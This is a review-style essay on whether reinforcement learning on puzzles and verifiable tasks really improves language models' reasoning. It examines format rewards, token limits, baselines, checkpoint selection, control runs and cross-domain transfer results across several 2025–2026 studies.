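*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, could improve without being rewarded for correct answers. The model started at 36.0% on MATH500. Training on 1,209 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers raised its score to 73.6%. When the training was repeated with a format reward, given for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, the model still reached 65.0%. So 29 of the 38 points could be gained without any information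 about correctness. On AIME 2024, the format reward raised the score only from 6.7% to 8.3%, while the correctness reward raised it to 17.1%.

The starting score was almost the same, at 35.8%, when another language model looked for the right answer anywhere in the text, so the model had not simply been writing correct answers in the wrong place. But up to about 40% of the starting model's answers ended in repetition, so it may often have failed to reach a final answer. Learning the format therefore seems to have included learning to finish an answer, which puzzle training could also teach, because a verifier gives no credit for an answer it cannot parse.

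Rewarding format alone can also have a small effect. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared its method with a format-only reward, which raised one model's scores on five benchmarks by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

Token limits can produce a similar illusion. If a test cuts answers off at a token limit and counts unfinished ones as wrong, a model that learns to finish sooner will score higher. Wang and colleagues tested R1-Distill-1.5B on MATH500 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and it scored 71.0% before training on the 1,209 problems and 85.4% after. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues gave the untrained model up to 32,768 tokens, it scored 84.9%. On AIME 2024, the trained model's 33.3% still beat the untrained model's 28.7% at the longer limit. The two teams' other settings also differed, and the trained model might also have scored higher with a longer limit.

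Training can also make answers longer, and a model that writes three times as much may score higher because it does more computation per question. That is a real improvement for anyone who accepts the extra computation, but the starting model might get some of it by using the same number of tokens to write several answers and choose the most common one. A fair comparison therefore sets a length limit that few answers reach and reports how long the answers were.

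A gain also looks larger if the starting model's score is under-measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning against official figures and standardised tests. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below what others had measured, and in quite a few, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when tested properly.

Wang and colleagues, whose paper was among the seven, reported a starting score of 51.0% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Wang and colleagues also tested the model without training but with one worked example in the prompt, which raised the score to 75.4%. Training on the same example gave 79.2%. Training therefore added about 4 points over the better prompt, compared with 28 over the starting score. This model is unusually sensitive to its prompt. The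 Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless filler text raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

The argument from low baselines has a gap. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not re-test the trained models, which might also have scored higher under better conditions. If so, some of the gains would remain.

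Hochlehnert and colleagues did re-test trained models, though not all from the same papers. They tested them all on the same software and type of hardware, with settings tuned for each model. This matters because changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, could change a score by up to 15 points, and moving one model to different hardware could change its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The table gives some of their results as percentages, with the standard deviation between runs.

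| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

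The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Of the nine models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved substantially on MATH500. However, LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 10 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and essentially nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam, though contamination could produce the same pattern. All these models were trained on mathematics, so the audit does not show whether training on puzzles works, but puzzle studies use many of the same tests.

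Researchers can also overestimate a gain by choosing which version of the model to report. Training software regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Wang and colleagues saved one every 20 steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and by default reported the checkpoint with the best average on the six tests themselves. If training did nothing and each of 100 checkpoints had a random error of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than the starting model. In their results, choosing the best checkpoint separately for each test raised one AIME 2024 score from 23.8% to 27.1%. The effect of choosing checkpoints this way is far too small to explain the 38-point gain on MATH500, but it could explain a gain of a few points. Researchers can avoid it by using separate problems to choose the checkpoint, or by deciding in advance when to stop training.

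Training also depends on chance, since the random seed affects which puzzles come up and which answers the model samples. The only way to find out whether a second run would produce an equally good model is to do one, because testing the final model repeatedly only measures the result of the first run.

### Control runs

Careful testing can show that a model improved, but to show that the puzzles caused the improvement, researchers need to repeat the training with one component changed.

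A format-only run uses the same puzzles but rewards every answer that the verifier can parse, right or wrong. If the model's mathematics score rises as much as it does with the normal reward, solving the puzzles correctly did not contribute to the gain.

In a random-reward run, answers are rewarded at random, whether or not they are correct. In one experiment that Chandak and colleagues quote, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. The training algorithm may be part of the reason. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave the GRPO algorithm a choice between two actions with the same average reward, and it drifted towards whichever one the model already preferred. A random-reward run on puzzles would show how much of a gain comes from such drift.

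A fair test should also train a separate copy of the model on other data, with the same number of steps and rollouts and the same token limit. This data could be ordinary mathematics problems or a task too simple to teach any reasoning. If it helps as much as the puzzles do, the puzzles have no special value. When a recipe mixes puzzles with mathematics, the control should replace the puzzles with more mathematics.

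Wang and colleagues' main result shows how little the content of the training data can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, and it averaged 35.7% across six mathematics tests, compared with 35.9% after training on all 1,209 problems. Training on a different single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, gave 35.0%. The model could already do nearly all of that problem before training, and the answer in the data was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7).

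Training on one mathematics problem raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. If one mathematics problem can improve science scores this much, a similar gain after training on thousands of puzzles does not show that the model learned any science from them.

Finally, the experiment needs several starting models, preferably from different families. When both were trained on the same 1,209 problems and scored at their best checkpoint for each test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 39 points on MATH500 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 5. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the most surprising results in this field come mainly from Qwen2.5 models on well-known mathematics tests, and often do not appear with Llama. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such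 conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task. A result from one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

Comparing a puzzle run with three controls on each of three models takes twelve training runs, each of which can last days. The quickest check needs no training. Before claiming a gain, researchers can test the starting model with a good prompt, a worked example and a generous limit on answer length.

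## Transfer from some puzzles to others

Several experiments suggest that training on puzzles tends to help less with other puzzles than with subjects such as mathematics, although we might expect the reverse.

### Within and across categories

Stojanovski and colleagues sorted the puzzles in Reasoning Gym into categories. Algorithmic tasks include spelling words backwards and rotating grids of numbers, games include small Sudokus and the Tower of Hanoi, and cognition tasks include reading words drawn in large letters made of symbols. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO.

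In their first experiment, they trained the model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from that category. Its score rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. They tested each model three times on the same 50 problems. If we treat these as 150 independent answers, the algebra gain is about three times its standard error, the algorithmic gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the cognition gain could easily be due to chance.

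The games result deserves particular caution because Stojanovski and colleagues cite it as a sign that training can produce "entirely new reasoning capabilities". The model went from no correct answers to 3.3%, or five out of 150, and all five could come from two of the 50 problems. However, the sample may have been larger, or some answers may have received partial credit, since other scores, such as 59.7%, are impossible with 150 answers marked right or wrong. All the scores would fit a total of 300 answers, in which case 3.3% would be ten.

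In a second experiment, they trained each model on a single category and tested it on others. The table shows the changes in percentage points, and dashes mark pairs they do not report.

| Test category | Score before | After algebra | After algorithmic | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
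| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |

Some of these gains are much larger than those within a category. However, the results cover only 14 of the 25 possible pairs, and the other 11 might differ. Neither algebra nor logic training helped with games, and scores on ARC-style grid tasks fell by about two points after algebra or games training.

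It isn't obvious why algorithmic training helps so much with algebra. An example configuration for the algorithmic run lists ten tasks, including Caesar ciphers, base conversion and rotating matrices. Perhaps the model learned to carry out long procedures carefully, which also helps with equations. It may also have learned to present its answers in a form the verifier accepts. Geometry prompts in Reasoning Gym require answers that contain only the angle, coordinates or radius, with decimals rounded to three places. A model that starts at 0.8% may be failing partly because its answers are in the wrong format.

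Part of the early rise in rewards came from learning the format. The table shows only accuracy, but better formatting can raise accuracy too, by making more answers readable.

The table allows a rough check on whether the model learned only to format its answers. If it did, the type of training should make little difference to the gain on a given test. Arithmetic and cognition fit this pattern, with almost equal gains from two kinds of training. In geometry, however, algorithmic training added 22.3 points and games training only 6.0. Some of the geometry gain therefore probably depended on what the model practised. But learning on games also levelled off early, so the model trained on games may have learned less of everything.

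Prompts may also explain why Qwen's training on generated mathematics exercises helped so much more on MATH than on GSM8K. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples showing the model how to answer, while the MATH prompts included none. A model that had mainly learned how to present answers would improve on MATH but not on GSM8K, as Qwen did. Llama barely improved on either, perhaps because the two models learned different things in pretraining.

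### More kinds of puzzle

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a wider range of training puzzles helps with unfamiliar ones. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 50 held-out environments with 50 problems each. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph. All four models did better on the held-out environments with each larger training set.

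Models trained on multiplication did worse than models trained in the same way on more varied problems, even though multiplication can supply unlimited problems of increasing difficulty. Similarly, He and colleagues trained models in environments written by a language model and kept the total number of training problems fixed. Increasing the number of environments substantially improved performance on other tests.

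Two features of Zeng and colleagues' test make it harder to interpret. Multiplication was the only environment they tried on its own, and it is a narrow choice. A model trained only on logic puzzles might have done better. The overlap between training and test puzzles also grew with the number of environments, since CountdownEqual, which closely resembles a test puzzle, was only in the largest set. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this overlap rather than from better general reasoning, though covering more kinds of puzzle is useful to a developer either way.

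### Building new puzzles from old ones

Writing hundreds of environments takes a lot of work, so *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines existing ones automatically. Its method, RACES, treats each environment as a function that turns an input into one correct output. If one function's output has the right type to be another's input, RACES can chain them. The result is itself an environment, so RACES can extend the chain again.

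As a toy example, suppose that three environments double a number, reverse its digits and add up its digits. Starting from 47, the chain gives 94, then 49, then 13. RACES can turn such chains into several kinds of problem:

- In a sequential problem, the model sees the steps in order and must give every intermediate result. The reward is the share of steps completed before the first mistake, so a model that gets 94 right and then makes an error earns one third.
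- In a sorting problem, the model sees the start (47), the end (13) and the steps in a random order, and must arrange them correctly. Any order that works earns the reward. Here, reversing first also works, because it gives 74, then 148, then 13.
- A selection problem adds steps that do not belong, and the model must leave them out.

A further format, called parallel, doesn't use chains. It puts several unrelated problems in one prompt and averages the rewards.

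Xiang and colleagues compared training on combined environments with ordinary training, which used the same 300 environments singly, for the same number of problems and steps. They tested the models on mathematics, code, Enigmata's puzzles, following instructions and questions about long documents. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 48.2% before training, 48.8% after ordinary training and 51.3% after training on combined environments. For Qwen3-14B, the averages were 58.8%, 60.1% and 61.1%. On Enigmata alone, combining environments rather than using them singly added 1.2 points for the first model and 1.0 for the second.

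The comparison gave the combined runs an advantage. Each sequential or parallel problem contained between 2 and 12 ordinary tasks, with an average of seven, so the models in these runs trained on many more tasks even though the number of problems was the same. A fairer test would also match the number of tasks or the amount of computing.

Results from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model suggest that adding environments helps less once there are many. Going from 50 to 300 ordinary environments raised the model's average from 50.2% to 50.4%. With combined environments, the same increase raised it from 50.8% to 51.9%. So 50 combined environments did slightly better than 300 ordinary ones, although a gap of 0.4 points could easily be chance. These results don't contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, who started from a single environment and tested only on other puzzles.

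The same model also showed that faster learning on the training problems does not always lead to better transfer. It earned higher rewards throughout ordinary training than on combined environments, but its average score on the outside tests soon levelled off at about 50.5%. On combined environments, it learned more slowly but kept improving on the tests. Combinations can also be too hard. Xiang and colleagues left selection problems out of this model's training because it almost never solved them.

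### Where logic and puzzles gained little

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *When Domains Interact*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were all knights-and-knaves riddles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The puzzles came from Enigmata's 36 types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

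| Training domain | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Knights and knaves | Enigmata puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All four kinds of training raised mathematics scores by at least 18 points. But only training on puzzles made much difference on the puzzle test, where the other three models scored between 4% and 6% after training. Yang and colleagues conclude that logic and puzzle skills are largely specific to their domains.

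Most of the 18.5-point gain on GPQA from puzzle training may reflect learning to pick an option, with little improvement in science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the models started between 8% and 11%. They must often have failed to give an answer in a form that could be graded. After training on puzzles, the model reached 29.2%, only slightly better than guessing, and the models trained on logic and mathematics were still below 25%.

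Yang and colleagues also trained models on several domains in different orders. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% on MATH500 and 40.8% on GPQA, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Order also affected logic. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 63.8% on knights and knaves, even though logic came last, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone and 95.4% for one trained on all three domains mixed throughout.

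Training order mattered less for puzzles. Models trained on mathematics, science and puzzles scored between 17% and 21% on puzzles, and mixed training gave the highest score. Adding puzzles before or after mathematics lowered the MATH500 score by 3 or 4 points compared with training on mathematics alone.

These results suggest that mixing is a sensible default, but they come from one model, with one score for each order, so some of the differences could be due to luck in training. The test conditions also seem to have changed between experiments, since the model trained only on mathematics scores 82.8% on MATH500 here and 66.3% in the earlier comparison.

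### Why the results differ

One reason is that researchers use "domain" for very different amounts of variety. Yang and colleagues' logic domain is a single puzzle type, so the final score of 97.7% after logic training shows only that the model could solve new knights-and-knaves riddles. Like Zeng and colleagues' multiplication run, this training covered only one type of problem, so we shouldn't expect it to help much with 36 other puzzle types. Training on those 36 types raised the knights-and-knaves score by 12.8 points, more than training on mathematics or science did.

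Results are similar for models that also take images as input. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) used three picture puzzles, including jigsaws, and found that training on one made the model worse at the others. Training on a mixture of all three improved performance on each, but this did not test transfer to new puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) suggests that training on puzzles in a fixed format can also make a model dependent on that format.

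Transfer also depends on what the model could already do. In both Reasoning Gym and the four-domain experiment, training on other categories improved mathematics the most, and games or puzzles gained little. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining included plenty of mathematics but few puzzles, so almost any training can bring out mathematical skill. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables benefited little. Within mathematics, the easier MATH500 gained more than AIME.

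This could also explain why transfer often works better in one direction than the other. In *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual puzzles, logic training added 11.0 points on held-out cognition tasks, while cognition training added 5.8 on logic tasks. *Gym-V* suggests that some skills are prerequisites for others, but performance on cognition tasks may be easier to improve, whatever the model trains on.

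The pretraining explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate it from other causes. Learning the answer format would produce much the same pattern, because proper formatting helps a model a lot on mathematics it already knows but not on puzzles it can't solve. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Stojanovski and colleagues report a run that rewarded format alone, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

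## Training on puzzles alone and testing on other subjects

When a model trains on both puzzles and mathematics, as in Enigmata's recipe, its mathematics score may improve only because of the mathematics training. Several teams have avoided this problem by training on puzzles alone. Mathematics scores usually rose, but few of these experiments include the control runs needed to show whether the puzzles caused the gains.

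### Two early results

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a 7-billion-parameter model, on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave making a true statement, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave, and because her statement is false, Oliver is a knight.

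A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one −1.5 and an unreadable one −2. Correct formatting added a point and incorrect formatting subtracted one. The training puzzles had three to seven characters. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-character puzzles, which were larger than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%.

Xie and colleagues then tested the model on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and on the AMC, the easier competition that leads to the AIME. They report gains of 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC, relative to starting scores that they show only in a graph. A rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would be a 125% gain, or about six more correct answers on the 120 AIME problems from those years.

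The researchers conclude that the model learned abstract ways of solving problems. During training, its puzzle answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and words such as "verify" became more common. But the model was already doing some checking and exploring by step 10, after about 80 puzzles, and these habits then grew gradually. The starting model could probably already check its work and explore, and training made it do so more often.

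Xie and colleagues don't report training on any other data, so their experiment can't show whether logic puzzles are especially useful. They may not be, since in Yang and colleagues' four-domain experiment, training on science questions raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on knights and knaves puzzles did.

Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven games: Sudoku, nonograms, cryptarithms, magic squares, zebra puzzles, knights and knaves, and deciding whether a graph is connected. Magic squares and cryptarithms are close to mathematics. In a cryptarithm, the solver replaces letters with digits so that a sum such as SEND + MORE = MONEY is correct. The paper doesn't name the starting model or give the number of training puzzles. The table gives the scores before and after training on all seven games.

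| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao 2024 (Chinese university entrance exam) | 33.0% | 47.3% | +14.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 55.0% | +7.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | +6.7 |
| MATH | 66.3% | 67.3% | +0.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6% | 31.9% | −0.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 91.6% | −0.8 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.5% | 24.3% | −2.2 |
| Average | 44.5% | 48.2% | +3.7 |

The average rose only because of AIME, AMC and Gaokao, the three smallest tests. The model answered two more questions correctly on AIME and three more on AMC. The Gaokao scores fit a test of 91 questions, on which the model would have gone from 30 correct answers to 43. That gain is about twice its standard error, but it is also the largest across the seven tests, so it is probably partly due to luck. On the other four tests, the score fell by an average of 0.7 points.

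Training on one game at a time changed the average less. Nonograms, in which number clues reveal a hidden picture, raised it by 2.3 points, and zebra puzzles lowered it by 0.6.

Wong and colleagues also sorted the mathematics problems by branch. Nonograms helped most with geometry, and cryptarithms helped with algebra and number theory. Number grids such as Sudoku sometimes lowered scores on logic problems, and scores in applied and computational mathematics fell slightly after every kind of puzzle. The gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, while scores on the easiest and hardest problems stayed flat or fell a little.

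They explain these patterns by the skills each puzzle requires. For example, nonograms and geometry both involve fitting local clues into a consistent whole. This is plausible, but it is easy to find a similar explanation for almost any pattern, and some of the differences may be chance. They also credit part of the algebra gain to Kakuro, which is not among their seven games. They report no training runs that used non-puzzle data or rewarded format alone, although format earned part of the reward.

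### Puzzles compared with mathematics and code

*Can One Domain Help Others?* provides some of the missing comparisons. It starts from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had only been pretrained and an instruct model that had also been trained to follow instructions. It trains separate copies on 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles, on 2,400 zebra-style puzzles from the Logic Puzzle Baron collection, on both puzzle sets, on 10,000 mathematics problems, or on 12,000 programming problems. In the two code tests, HumanEval and MBPP, the model has to write short programs.

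| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 56.4% | 10.0% | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Knights and knaves | 68.4% | 20.0% | 60.4% | 51.8% |
| Zebra-style puzzles | 69.0% | 10.0% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Both kinds of puzzle | 67.6% | 10.0% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| Mathematics | 76.0% | 13.3% | 82.0% | 39.2% |
| Code | 50.8% | 6.7% | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Instruct model, untrained | 69.0% | 13.3% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
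| Knights and knaves | 73.2% | 23.3% | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Zebra-style puzzles | 69.4% | 13.3% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Both kinds of puzzle | 72.4% | 23.3% | 80.5% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics | 72.6% | 10.0% | 78.1% | 53.6% |
| Code | 72.0% | 16.7% | 84.2% | 68.4% |

In the base model, training on puzzles raised the MATH500 score by 11 to 13 points, more than half the gain from training on mathematics problems. Training on code lowered the score by 6 points, so not just any training would have raised it. But this comparison partly measures formatting, because the code-trained model often gave answers in a form the checker couldn't read.

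The instruct model, which could already follow instructions, gained 4.2 points on MATH500 after training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, 3.6 after training on mathematics and 3.0 after training on code. With only 500 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. So for this model, there is no evidence that puzzles are better than the other training data, though they did about as well as real mathematics problems.

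The AIME scores are less reliable. For the base model trained on knights and knaves, a second table lists 10% on AIME 2024 instead of 20%, although the scores on the other six tests are the same in both tables. One of the two figures is probably a mistake. If the 20% is wrong, the base model gained nothing on AIME from any of the puzzle data.

Coding performance often got worse. Training on knights and knaves puzzles lowered HumanEval scores by about 9 points in both models, and MBPP by 13 in the base model. Training on both kinds of puzzle avoided most of the loss and raised the base model's HumanEval score by 9 points. *Can One Domain Help Others?* attributes the losses to the fixed format of the puzzle answers, and says more varied training data would reduce the problem.

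The same study shows that scores after puzzle training can depend strongly on format. The instruct model trained on knights and knaves scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt template used in training, but 1.8% with Qwen's own template. The checker probably couldn't find the model's answers in the second case, since changing the prompt is unlikely to have removed nearly all of its mathematical ability.

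Puzzle training can also make a model worse at mathematics if the puzzles are too hard. When the base model was trained on the zebra-style puzzles with a reward only for completely correct grids, training collapsed and its MATH500 score fell from 56.4% to 41.8%. The gains in the table come from training with partial credit for each correct cell.

### From pencil puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil and colleagues' pencil-puzzle experiment is the most detailed puzzle-only study. The starting model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, solved none of the test puzzles. After it was trained to imitate DeepSeek Reasoner's solutions, it solved between 22.5% and 45% of them, depending on the puzzle type. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the solve rate to between 53.5% and 79.5%.

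The table gives its mathematics scores at each stage. The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the model after imitation.

| Stage | OlymMATH hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | OlymMATH easy, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
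| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% | 71.0% |

On AIME 2025 and the easier olympiad problems, nearly all the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning made a substantial difference only at pass@32 on the hard problems. On those problems, a single answer was still wrong about 97% of the time, so the model solves the extra problems only occasionally.

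To find out how the model's reasoning had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues split each answer into pieces of about 80 to 250 tokens, cutting at paragraph breaks and at phrases such as "Wait" or "Case 1". They labelled each piece as planning, setting up notation, listing cases, hypothesising, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising or other.

Two DeepSeek models first labelled 35,000 pieces. The researchers revised the instructions until the two models agreed on 86% of a test sample, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the labels, because using the large ones on every answer would have cost too much. The small model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure of agreement with the DeepSeek labels, so many individual labels are probably wrong. Averages over thousands of answers are more reliable if the mistakes don't all go in the same direction.

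This classifier showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more persistent but less likely to change its approach. The figures below are averages per answer on the hard olympiad problems. A chain is an unbroken run of computing, checking and setting up notation.

| Stage | Longest chain, in steps | Hypothesising steps | Backtracking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
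| After imitation | 3.2 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| With novelty bonus | 4.1 | 1.20 | 0.41 |

The longest chain doubled in length, while hypothesising fell by about 70% and backtracking by 80%. On the training puzzles, hypothesising and backtracking both fell by at least 95% within 20 training steps. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise a good approach to these puzzles, so trying alternatives rarely changed the outcome. The first approach is more likely to fail on an unfamiliar olympiad problem, and a model that seldom backtracks will be stuck with it.

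### The novelty bonus

To preserve these habits, Maniparambil and colleagues added a bonus for unusual correct answers. They kept a frozen copy of the model from just after imitation and measured how unexpected each new answer was to it. An answer's novelty score is

s = the average of −log p over its 100 least expected tokens,

where p is the probability that the frozen copy gives to a token. They compare this score with those of the other correct answers to the same puzzle:

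z = (s − mean) / standard deviation, limited to between −2 and 2.

The reward for a correct answer then changes by 0.1 × z, where z is how many standard deviations its novelty score is above average. A score one standard deviation below average therefore lowers the reward by 0.1. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model can't increase its reward by writing nonsense.

The method computes its novelty bonus from only the 100 least expected tokens in each answer, because most of the 25,000 or so tokens are routine. Averaged over all tokens, the novelty scores of correct answers to the same puzzle had a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.276 for the 100 least expected. The paper argues that the smaller spread would have made the bonus too weak. But the formula divides by the standard deviation, so the bonus would have been about the same size either way. The 100 tokens may still be the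 better choice if they capture real decisions and the rest are mostly noise.

With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its own earlier level. For example, one problem asks for the smallest value of an expression in three positive variables. The ordinary model proved that the value could not be below 480, noted that no choice of variables reached 480, and gave 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus first set all three variables equal, which gave 784. It then checked this assumption, found it was wrong, and started again with a different method, which led to the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

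Such cases explain only part of the gain. The model trained with the novelty bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary one did not. Of its 512 attempts at these problems, 24 succeeded, and only three of those combined hypothesising with backtracking, the pattern the researchers were looking for. The combination was still about eight times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. In a smaller pilot experiment, a general reward for more random output led to the same peak pass@32 as the novelty bonus, 28%, but training was less stable.

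### How much of the gain is real

The test had only 100 problems, so the gain from any single stage could be chance. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary model missed but missed nine that the ordinary model solved, for a net gain of seven. If two equally good models disagreed on 25 problems, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time.

The evidence for ordinary reinforcement learning is similarly weak. The model solved 23 problems before this stage and 29 after, but it solved only 13 both times, gaining 16 and losing 10.

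Much of this turnover is probably sampling luck. The model's 24 successes were spread over 16 problems, so it solved at least half of those problems only once in 32 attempts. If its true success rate on a problem is 1 in 32, it has a 36% chance of failing all of the next 32 attempts.

The evidence for the recipe as a whole is much stronger. Maniparambil and colleagues count 29 newly solved problems and five lost ones over the full recipe, a split that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. That is a net gain of 24, but their main results show a gain of 20, and they don't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning with the bonus also seems to help compared with imitation alone. It gained 24 problems and lost nine, which would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the researchers chose the reinforcement-learning checkpoints by their mathematics scores and the imitation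 checkpoint by its puzzle score, which somewhat favours reinforcement learning.

Even if the gain is real, it could come from DeepSeek Reasoner's style of reasoning rather than from the puzzles. Answers were probably also much longer after imitation, since they contained far more steps, so the starting model could have made many more than 32 attempts with the same amount of computing. The reinforcement-learning stages also began after imitation, so they don't show what a model would learn from puzzles without first imitating DeepSeek Reasoner.

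Training a second copy of the model on the same teacher's solutions to a task involving neither puzzles nor mathematics would help separate these explanations. If that copy improved as much, the teacher's style would matter more than the puzzles. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the observed gain as better use of mathematical knowledge the model already had.

### Questions about invented people

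*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the missing controls, though it studies a different skill, answering questions that require several facts from different documents. It uses a program called PhantomWiki to generate small fictional worlds of 25 people, with an encyclopedia-style article about each person. A question might ask for the nephew of a friend of whoever likes birdwatching. The model has to find the birdwatcher, then the friends, then their nephews. It can't answer from memory because the people are fictional.

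They trained each model on 10,000 such questions, using GRPO. They also trained separate copies on 10,000 problems from each of three other sources: generated arithmetic word problems, and the family-relationship and knights-and-knaves environments from Reasoning Gym. They tested the models on five sets of questions that come with passages to read, some of them irrelevant. Most of the questions are about real people and places, as in HotpotQA. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model's answer includes.

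The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 56% to 131% after training on PhantomWiki. These gains are relative to low starting scores of 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue, a harder test. A 131% gain on 0.14 would bring the score to 0.32. All four kinds of training data produced gains, even though logic riddles and arithmetic look nothing like the test questions.

Kabra and colleagues also ran a control that the mathematics studies lacked, in which they rewarded the model only for putting its answer inside the required tags. Qwen3-0.6B's scores barely changed, going from 0.36 to 0.38 on HotpotQA and from 0.14 to 0.13 on MuSiQue, so its large gains from training on PhantomWiki can't come from learning the format. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA with the format reward alone, so much of its apparent transfer came from learning the format.

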